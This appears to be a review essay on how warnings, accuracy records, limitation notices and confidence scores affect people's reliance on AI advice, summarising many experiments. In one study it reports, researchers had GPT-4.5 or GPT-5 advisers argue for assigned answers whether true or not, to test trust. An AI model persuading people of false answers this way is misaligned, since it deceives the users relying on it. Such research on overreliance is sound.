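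One plausible reason for the contrast is that people could check the logic. Everything needed to test an argument is on the page, so a reader who is reminded to verify can go back to the question and may find the flaw. She can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar, so all she can do in response to the same reminder is trust the advice less. The tissue samples also fit this explanation, since people could check them at a glance. However, people who saw the disclaimer spent little more time on the advice than those who didn't, so if they did check more, they did it quickly.

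The evidence for this result is thin. It depends on two logic questions and is the only significant improvement in the ratio among a dozen overlapping comparisons. Bo and colleagues also counted switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, although this does not lower accuracy. The four groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they finally got right.

This experiment also reverses the pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues found. People who saw the disclaimer rated the advice as less helpful but not less accurate. Yet they gave it less weight on the jars and were better at choosing when to follow it on the logic questions.

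### What a cheap warning can be worth

A company can add a general warning without changing the model or knowing which answers are wrong. A single sentence takes readers almost no time to read, so even a modest reduction in over-reliance might justify including one.

The value of a general warning depends on how much people trusted the system beforehand. Participants in Vicente and Matute's study repeated the AI's wrong answers about a third of the time on samples they would almost always have classified correctly alone, so more caution could hardly have hurt them. Students in Kıyak's study rarely changed their minds in response to ChatGPT's advice. If that advice had been good, a warning that lowered their trust further would have made them perform worse.

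These experiments lasted minutes, but people see the notice on a real chatbot for months. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff tune out alarms that go off too often. They think it may suit new or occasional users best, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely, which would also hint at where to look for errors. Blanchard and colleagues add that the company posting the disclaimer usually also advertises the product as reliable.

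Lawyers' use of AI provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that by May 2026 listed 1,434 legal cases involving material made up by AI. They take this as a sign that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or laborious. The database only includes cases involving made-up material, so it cannot show how many lawyers looked up a citation because of a warning.

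## Accuracy records and notices of known weaknesses

Someone who reads a general warning learns that a system can be wrong, but not how often. An accuracy record shows how often the system is right, usually as a percentage. The percentage is the same beside every answer, so it cannot show which answers are wrong. It could still help people decide how readily to accept the system's answers, because they should accept more from a system that is right 95% of the time than from one that is right 60%. This only works if people respond to the size of the number and not just to its presence.

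### A percentage that raised trust even at 50%

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone got 51.1% right, about the same as guessing. A simple statistical model got 87% right. People who saw the model's prediction for each review got 61.9% right, and people who were also told that the model was about 87% accurate got 74.6% right.

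Much of that gain could have come from people following the model more often, even if they were no better at judging when to follow it. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, someone who picks at random which verdicts to follow would be correct 62% of the time when following 66% of them, and 74% of the time when following 83%. But people who read the figure also followed correct verdicts significantly more often than incorrect ones, which suggests some improvement in judgement.

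Lai and Tan then showed other groups the same verdicts with false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% or 50%. With two possible answers, a model that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so people who believed the 50% figure should have ignored the verdicts. But people shown that figure followed the model only a little less than people shown higher figures, and significantly more than people shown no figure.

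Lai and Tan connect this with research showing that many people, including doctors, find it hard to interpret numbers and act on them. They also found that people followed the model more when random words in the reviews were highlighted as if to explain its verdicts, which suggests that people respond to extra detail of any kind. A percentage may similarly reassure people that somebody has tested the system, whatever the test found.

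A small change of wording removed most of the effect. For one group, Lai and Tan followed the 50% figure with the statement that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times". These people followed the model about 10% less than those who saw only the percentage, and not detectably more than those who saw no figure. The added words apparently made them think of the five mistakes, which "50%" alone had not.

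People had responded sensibly to a false number. The model was actually right 87% of the time, so the clearer wording also made their own answers less accurate, by about 7%. A company that publishes an accuracy record therefore has to get the figure right and present it in a way people will understand.

### After people have seen the results

People who use a system for a while may form their own view of its accuracy, and the published figure may then stop mattering. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this using data from speed dating. In each of 40 rounds, participants read about a real person and their date, predicted whether the person would want to meet the date again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

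In the first experiment, 1,994 people read that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or read no figure. The figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies. They had also chosen 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so everyone saw identical advice. Halfway through, participants saw how many of the first 20 predictions they and the model had got right. The model's accuracy on these was always 80%.

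Before that screen, the stated accuracy significantly affected both how often people switched to the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted it. Afterwards, the effect was smaller but remained. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

A second experiment varied how accurate the model was on the first 20 predictions people saw. The stated accuracy still affected their trust afterwards if the model had got all 20 right, but had at most a very small effect if it had got only 55% right. A third experiment confirmed that the accuracy people observed changed their trust whatever figure they had read. It is reasonable for people to give the stated figure less weight after seeing the model perform, but 20 predictions are a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will get fewer than 15 of 20 right about one time in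 five.

Yin and colleagues also looked at how each person's trust changed after the screen. People seemed to compare the model's score with their own and trust it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Most published records don't include the user's own score, so a user may abandon a model for its mistakes even when her own are worse, as Dietvorst's participants did.

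### Four experiments on an adviser's track record

Yin's participants received their feedback as a single score. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discover an adviser's record through conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

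In most cases the adviser was an AI model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. On the first four questions the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, so anyone who agreed with it in the end had changed their answer. The participants' instructions warned in general terms that the adviser might not always be correct and advised them to think critically.

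Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how often people adopted the AI adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, a question they felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, a question they felt unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
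| 3: 106 students, a question they were sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: 97 students, a question they were sure of and had right | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4: 140 adults, mostly sure of their answer | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

People learned to follow the good adviser more than the bad one only when they saw the correct answers. Without those answers, people in the second experiment were no less likely to follow an adviser after it had been wrong four times in a row. In the third, they followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but the gap could easily be chance. The third experiment is the best evidence on feedback because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned who received it, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

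Even with feedback, students in the first experiment followed the always-wrong adviser 61% of the time. They knew it had often been wrong, and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the always-right adviser. But their confidence in their own answer to the fifth question averaged only 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that people so unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. In the third experiment, where confidence averaged 95%, feedback reduced how often people followed the always-wrong adviser to 21%.

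The same experiment also shows that a good record can mislead people. The adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, so the 67% who followed the previously perfect adviser gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Only 38% of people who had seen no feedback did so. Feedback made people more vulnerable to the good adviser's one mistake and less vulnerable to the bad adviser. It was reasonable to take seriously an adviser who had just been right four times out of four, but people's trust was based on that record, not on any information about the fifth answer itself.

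People could not tell true advice from false on questions they felt unsure about. In the first experiment, they adopted the adviser's last answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that was not significant. Their accuracy on such questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, about 217 other students had no conversation and saw only a line such as "The correct answer is", followed by the adviser's choice. With feedback, 25% of them followed the previously perfect source on the last question and 6% followed the always-wrong one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People therefore learn about a source that only states its answer in much the same way as they learn about a chatbot, by noticing whether it turns out to be right. The conversation also made wrong answers more persuasive.

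The fourth experiment also included human advisers, who were other participants. A perfect record hardly changed how many people followed a human adviser (51% followed the always-right ones and 45% the half-right ones), but it raised the share who followed the AI adviser from 55% to 90%. This may be because people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. The human advisers also argued less well, sometimes giving bad reasons for correct answers, which could have cancelled the benefit of having been right.

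### Where users never learn the truth

People trusted the AI adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin wary and trust it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, people adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time in their first disagreement with it, before it had any record. A good record could raise this only a little, and only visible mistakes reduced trust. Without feedback, people therefore keep trusting a poor system as much as they would any other.

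Chatbot users often get no feedback of this kind. They mostly ask about things they do not already know, so errors are hard for them to notice. The results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late and have many causes, and questions about history or a friend's motives may never get a definite answer. Someone could use a system for years in these areas without learning anything about its accuracy.

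People had some ability to notice errors themselves. On the first question of the first two experiments, when they disagreed with the adviser and felt confident, they adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. But students who had resisted several of the adviser's false claims still trusted it on the last question as much as anyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to decide that the adviser was unreliable.

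An accuracy record might fill this gap, because it reports feedback that someone else was able to collect. Jones and colleagues did not test one. Yin's halfway screen is closer to such a test, since participants adjusted their trust to the model's overall score without ever learning which of its predictions were right. That summary came from the experimenters, but one from a trusted tester may have the same effect. However, the screen covered predictions that participants had just seen, while a published record covers other people's questions, which may be easier than the reader's own.

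Results could be better or worse outside the laboratory. Jones's participants earned no money for correct answers and had only five short conversations, all in one session. People with money at stake and months of use might pick up more clues. But the participants also received immediate, indisputable feedback, which is rare outside the laboratory.

### Choosing among systems of unknown quality

A published record may be most useful before someone has chosen a system. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned about ten US cents for each correct decision and learned after each one whether it was correct.

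Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. People with no disclosure saw only the systems' names. People with partial disclosure also saw an accuracy figure for each system, either about 90% or about 65%. All the good systems had the high figure, but so did a third of the bad ones, like a product that does well on a standard test but fails in use. Any system with the low figure was therefore bad, while the high figure only made a system more likely to be good.

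The expected accuracies in the table follow from this set-up. Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed people would get about 55% right on their own. The last column converts the coins gained from partial disclosure into correct decisions.

| Bad systems in the pool | Expected accuracy, picking any system | Expected accuracy, picking only systems with the high figure | Extra correct decisions per ten with partial disclosure |
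|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Even an incomplete record helped considerably in the first two markets. When people saw the figures, they handed over about as many decisions as before but chose better systems. Their reliance shifted from worse systems to better ones, as it should when trust is calibrated across systems.

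When nine systems were bad, the accuracy figures were of little use, because even a system with the high figure had a three-in-four chance of being bad. People would have done best to make every decision themselves, but they still handed over about a third. They would have had to realize that a 90% label is less reliable when most systems are bad, which is hard to work out from experience. Their estimates of how many systems were bad stayed wrong, too high when few were bad and too low when many were.

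A difference in design may reconcile this result with Jones's finding that people learn from feedback. Jones's participants dealt with a single adviser, while Erlei and colleagues refreshed the pool of systems after every decision. Their participants could therefore learn about the market in general, but could not return to a system that had served them well or avoid one that had failed them.

Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure with 30 people, only in the market with nine bad systems. These participants also saw a quality rating for each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty. They made about three more correct decisions in ten than people with no disclosure. Yet they used the good system for only 58% of decisions. Using it for all 30 decisions would have earned them an average of 147 more coins, equivalent to about five correct answers. Erlei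 and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but didn't test these against each other.

The gap between the good and bad systems was extreme, and no real label identifies a good system with certainty. A real system that was right on only 15% of yes-or-no questions would even be useful, since people could do the opposite of what it recommended. Participants could not do this because they saw a system's answer only after handing over the decision. The misleading 90% figures are more realistic, because companies have reason to publish the tests on which their systems do well. The more companies with poor products do this, the less buyers can rely on a good figure.

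### Telling people about a limitation

A company can also disclose what its system does badly. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 British adults, who saw an AI's verdicts on 15 pictures of skin lesions. Beside each picture were the AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the verdict's reliability and a map of the areas that had influenced the verdict. Participants rated their trust in each verdict from 0 to 100 and estimated its accuracy.

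Each person first read one of five introductions. One had no examples of the AI's verdicts. Three had two examples each, either two confident verdicts, two unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth also had one of each, and showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could change the AI's verdict a great deal.

People who read this last introduction trusted the verdicts more than people who had seen no examples, despite its notice of limitations. Their average trust rating was 73, compared with 67, and their estimates of accuracy were about 6 points higher. But the notice itself may have had very little effect, because people who saw one confident and one unconfident example without it averaged 71, which is not significantly different from 73. As with Lai and Tan's random highlights, people may simply have trusted the AI more when they had more information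 about it.

To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues calculated how far each person's ratings were from the AI's actual performance, using six benchmarks such as its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. Only the introduction with the limitations reliably made a difference. Compared with the introduction without examples, it significantly changed this distance on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent, which makes the results poor grounds for recommending such notices. In a questionnaire about the AI system as a whole, the introduction with the limitations had no reliable effect once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with.

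People saw different sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, while the introductions added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the AI's verdicts were, and that this experience mattered more than anything they had read beforehand.

The numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. Suppose everyone gave every verdict a trust rating of 70. People whose AI was right on 70% of their cases would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right on 50% would be off by 20 points. The set of cases would explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed how accurate their AI was. The trust ratings are a fairer test. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in them and the introductions explained a further 5.4%,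 so the cases may have mattered slightly more, but not close to ten times as much.

Participants never learned which verdicts were correct, and their ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This fits Jones's finding that people learn little from experience without feedback. The notice that the AI is sensitive to blur and brightness is also useful only to someone who can recognise when a picture is blurred or bright enough to affect the AI's verdict.

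### One overall rate or a rate for each type of question

A more useful notice would point to particular cases. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about income tax and gets 80 right. A user who knows only this has the same reason to believe every answer, so she can't tell which 20 to doubt. If she could answer only 60% of such questions correctly herself, she does best by accepting every answer, including the 20 wrong ones.

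Now suppose 70 of the questions are about ordinary wages, and the chatbot gets 67 of them right. The other 30 are about income from abroad, and it gets 13 right. The overall rate is still 80%, but a user who knows both rates can accept the answers about wages and work out the others herself. She gets 67 right answers from the chatbot and 18 of her own, 85 in all. She has accepted 84% of the chatbot's right answers and only 15% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2, and she hasn't had to judge whether any single answer sounds convincing.

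She has still thrown away the 13 correct answers about foreign income, because she cannot tell which ones they were. To keep them, she would need an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct, like the confidence scores some systems display. A rate for each type of question requires less of the system, because testers can measure it in advance using questions with known answers.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested notices of this sort, which they call behaviour descriptions, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. One of their examples is a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Each of their 225 participants did one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI and 25 had the same help with descriptions of its weak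 points.

Everyone who had the AI's help read that it was 90% accurate. Each person labelled 30 items, including five from each of two groups on which the AI did much worse than usual. In the condition with descriptions, only these ten items had a note beside them, which gave the AI's accuracy for that type of item.

The descriptions could significantly improve people's accuracy, because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes on items with a description and relied on the AI more on items without one. Few of the disclosures covered so far have raised reliance on some items and lowered it on others. The increase on items without a description resembles the implied truth effect seen with fact-checks, but here the extra trust was deserved because the AI was more accurate on those items.

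People's ratings of how much they trusted the AI and how helpful it was did not change significantly, even though their behaviour did.

Cabrera and colleagues found that the benefit depended on whether people could already see that the AI was wrong, and on whether they could supply a better answer once they knew. A note that a system confuses two kinds of bird is of little use if the mistake is obvious or if the reader cannot tell the birds apart. A third of the items came from groups the AI handled poorly, so the gain in overall accuracy would probably be smaller where such items are rarer.

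An earlier experiment, reported in *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), had a less encouraging result. In it, 175 adults had to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judge which of two photographs showed more people. They received an AI's recommendations and either could or had to watch short videos about how the model worked, what data it had learned from, how well it did on that type of picture and what it had calculated for the question at hand. All four kinds of information led people to follow both right and wrong recommendations more. People even followed wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right without help.

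The videos about performance gave a rate for a type of picture, much as Cabrera's notes did, so a rate by type does not always improve discrimination. The most likely reason for the difference is the rates themselves. Suresh's models were right on 72% to 93% of the pictures of each type, so none of the figures gave people much reason to overrule them. Cabrera's notes appeared only where the AI was unusually weak, so seeing a note at all was a signal to be careful. The information in Suresh's experiment was also much longer, with up to two minutes of video per question.

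Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making clear what the user should do instead. If there were too many notes, people would learn to ignore them, as they do with frequent alarms. Retraining a model to fix one fault can cause others, and the data needed may be expensive or hard to find. Until a fault is repaired, a description can help people work around it. The description has to change whenever the model does. Otherwise, a user who has learned to double-check the answers about foreign income will keep doing so after an update has fixed them, and may not notice that the new version now gets the wages wrong.

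## Confidence scores shown beside each answer

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, usually as a percentage or a "high" or "low" label. Unlike an accuracy record, it can vary between answers, so it might have helped the user of the tax chatbot keep some of the correct answers about foreign income.

### What a score has to get right

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, 70% of the answers marked 70% should be correct. The table gives an invented example of a system that has answered 100 questions.

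| Score shown | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points too low |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | none |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points too high |

To get the average gap, researchers weight each row by its number of answers:

(20 × 10 + 30 × 0 + 50 × 10) ÷ 100 = 7 points

Researchers call this the expected calibration error. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models' scores, also uses a signed version, in which scores that are too low cancel out those that are too high. The signed gap here is only 3 points, so the system is slightly overconfident overall. Both figures describe groups of answers, and the expected calibration error can change if researchers group the scores differently.

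Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If a system gets 80 of 100 questions right and shows 80% beside every answer, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but readers learn only its overall accuracy and can't tell which answers are more likely to be right.

A second system also gets 80 of its 100 answers right, but it gives 80 of them a confidence score of 90% (72 are right) and the other 20 a score of 40% (8 are right). It too is perfectly calibrated. The reader from the first worked example gets half the questions right on her own. With the first system, her best option is to accept every answer, which gives her 80 right. With the second, she can accept the high-scoring answers and work out the other 20 herself, which gives her 72 + 10 = 82. She has then accepted 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 1.53, without judging how convincing any answer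 was.

If the second system showed 99% and 90% instead of 90% and 40%, its average gap would be about 17 points, and a newcomer would probably accept every answer. But someone who had learned that this system's 90% answers are probably wrong could still get 82. Bad calibration misleads people who take the scores at face value, but a score that never varies can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

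Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant 80% gives 0.5, the same as guessing, and both versions of the second system give 0.75. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out conditions under which people decide better with a less accurate AI because its scores separate right from wrong more clearly. Their experiment confirmed that better separation improves people's decisions.

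### The scores that language models produce

Language models can give a confidence score when asked, but these scores often fail to match how often the model is right, to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, or both. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and give a probability for each. The probabilities were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it did solve, so they still carried some information.

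The same confidence score can also correspond to different accuracy in different products. In a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence score of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average confidence score was only 89%.

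Separating right answers from wrong ones may be the harder problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that answered without first reasoning step by step. The confidence scores they gave when asked had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. The models' internal probabilities for each possible answer did better, at 0.62 to 0.80, but companies often don't make these available. On a test where all four models got fewer than half the questions right, one of them, Gemma 4, gave more than 98% of its answers a score of 100.

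Kumaran also let each model later change its answer to "I don't know". The scores predicted these changes better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, and the same was true of four reasoning models. A score of 95% may therefore partly reflect how likely the model is to stick to its answer.

### Good scores that did not improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) was an early test of confidence scores that matched the model's accuracy. Its 72 participants saw a few facts about people in 1994 American census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more and chose each time between their own prediction and the model's. Half the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the model was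 right about similar people.

People who saw the scores relied on the model considerably more than people who didn't when its confidence was above 80%, but no more when it was lower. People who didn't see the scores relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. So the scores calibrated people's trust from case to case, but didn't make their final predictions more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and model errors. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. When its confidence was high, people had usually reached the same answer already, so trusting it more changed little. When its confidence was low, the case was usually hard for people too. Rejecting an answer that is 60% likely to be right helps only if the person's own answer is more likely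 to be right.

The scores might have helped more if people had known facts that the model lacked. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from one version of the model and telling participants so, but this made no significant difference. That version was only one percentage point less accurate than the full one, so the extra fact gave people little advantage. A doctor who has examined the patient may have a much larger advantage over a model given only the scan. With only nine people in each of its eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

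### High and low confidence assigned at random

Zhang's participants made 60 predictions and learned the result of each. Most people who see a confidence score beside a chatbot's answer have no such training. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested how such people react to the scores in a study of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month.

Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a correct or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering the plant every day, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Beneath the answer, some people saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw source icons,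 with or without a sentence that sounded sure or unsure, and a control group saw only the answer.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The confidence mark therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither affected them much. Even answers marked low-confidence were rated well above the middle of the scale on average.

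Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence scores at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to have a high score as a right one. Their experiment therefore measures how much scores sway people, but it cannot show whether scores that tracked accuracy would calibrate their trust.

The mark's effect did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers, so we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the effects of the mark and of correctness add up. If every correct answer had carried a high mark and every incorrect one a low mark, the gap between their ratings would have grown from about 0.15 points to 0.30. If every mark had been reversed, the gap would have disappeared. Even perfect marks would therefore have left people rating correct and incorrect answers quite similarly.

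Participants then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust in the chatbot again. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell further when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence mark. Warren and colleagues compare this with algorithm aversion and suggest that people judge a confident mistake harshly because it breaks the expectation the mark created. Some of the larger fall probably occurred simply because trust was higher to begin with and had more room to drop.

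They suggest that it may be better for scores to err low, because people see following wrong advice as worse than ignoring good advice. That would protect the company's reputation, but a score that is always too low pushes users to reject good answers, much as a general warning can.

All of these results are opinions about a single screenshot. Participants had nothing to decide and no reason to study the score, so people choosing a real dose might pay more attention to it. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions. But asking the AI about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

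*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing scores as users would see them in practice. In the study, 192 participants each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four of them right. One group of 48 saw a bar showing the model's self-reported uncertainty about its whole answer. The researchers kept these scores even when the model was overconfident.

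| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 82% | 47% | 0.99 |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 56% | 0.57 |

Both changes are in the wrong direction, though the difference between them was not statistically significant. There was no sign of a benefit either. Final accuracy was 62% with the score and 66% without it, which was also not a significant difference. The score may have helped people decide what to check, because those who saw it reported searching the internet for 38% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones, compared with 48% and 57% without the score. But most of that change came from checking right answers less often, which saves time without catching errors.

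Showing uncertainty in more detail did not solve the problem. When Villavicencio and colleagues coloured individual words by how uncertain the model was, people agreed with the AI more, whether or not it was right. When they scored each step of the argument in a diagram, people clicked on fewer links and made fewer searches, perhaps because the argument looked as if it had already been checked. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) likewise found that uncertainty signals could do more harm than good if they came from a model's own weak estimates.

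### What people think "85%" means

Before their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, and found that they disagreed about what a confidence percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

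These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who reads 85% as the chance that the answer is right knows the whole answer may be wrong. Someone who reads it as the share of the answer that is accurate expects a mostly sound answer with a few mistakes, which could be dangerous when the answer is a single figure such as a dose. Someone who reads it as agreement with a source learns nothing about whether the source is right. Someone who thinks the answer has already been checked may not check it themselves, however accurate the score is.

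Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw the labels, a statistically significant difference. This might be because 30% sounds worse than "low". The result does not show which format is better, since lower trust is an improvement only when the answer is wrong.

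Some interviewees used the score to decide how much work to do. One said it would help determine "how much research I should put in myself". This is sensible if wrong answers get lower scores, and people can do it without knowing exactly what the percentage means. The interviewees also wanted to know how the system arrived at its score. A label such as "answers with this score were right 17 times out of 20 in tests" would at least rule out most of the mistaken readings, but the tests would have to be run first.

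### Learning to correct a biased score

People might also learn from experience how much to trust a system's confidence scores. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) first tested whether people notice without help that scores are too high or too low. They asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed, let them see an AI's answer and confidence score, and asked again. The AI's accuracy was always 70%, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

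Only 26% of people using the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high, and 29% of people using the underconfident AI noticed that its scores were too low. People followed wrong advice more often with the overconfident AI than with the calibrated one (41% against 28%), and rejected right advice more often with the underconfident AI than with the calibrated one (83% against 73%). The calibrated AI improved people's accuracy by 12 points, and the other two improved it by about 7.

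In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told people about the bias and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognised it. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more of its correct advice. Their results did not significantly improve, apparently because people who knew a score was too high still did not know how to correct it.

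People can learn the correction with more practice. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer, repeating the task 50 times. The AI was right half the time. The animations contained equal numbers of dots of each colour, so only the confidence score could help participants judge the AI's answers.

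For one group, right answers typically had a score of about 73% and wrong ones about 27%. A second group had an overconfident AI, with typical scores of about 88% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones. A third had an underconfident AI, with typical scores of about 50% and 12%. A fourth had an AI that gave high scores to its wrong answers and low scores to its right ones.

| Type of score | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
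|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People eventually used the biased scores as effectively as the standard ones. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of the wrong answers at first. By the end, they accepted only 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. They had become better at telling the two apart, with a final d′ of about 2.3. The reversed scores were much harder to use. At the end, 44% of the people who saw them were still doing little better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

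Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the AI's score, c, into the accuracy that a person perceives, v:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences between scores. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. At a score of 50% the last term is zero, so only b matters. In the overconfident group, b began at about 0.62, so people treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds b had fallen to −1.9, and they treated the same score as a 13% chance. Over those rounds w rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3, so they became less trusting in general but far more responsive to the score. People who failed to learn the reversed scores had a w close to zero, meaning they ended up ignoring the scores.

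The task was much easier than using a chatbot. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, while Kumaran's models reached at most 0.68 when asked for a score. Participants also got immediate feedback, which chatbot users rarely have. Participants had no judgement of their own to fall back on, which may be why learning about the bias helped them more than it helped the people identifying cities.

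### Uncertain earnings

Workers who use an estimate every day get regular feedback. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 American drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their pay from other drivers' past earnings in the same city. Unlike confidence scores, which show how likely an answer is to be right, these estimates describe how much an outcome may vary. But drivers still had to decide how much to rely on them, as people do with confidence scores.

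One group saw average earnings for each hour and for the week. A second saw a daily total instead of the weekly one. A third also saw a range from a pessimistic figure (10% of past earnings were lower) to an optimistic one (10% were higher). A fourth saw the range with more cautious wording.

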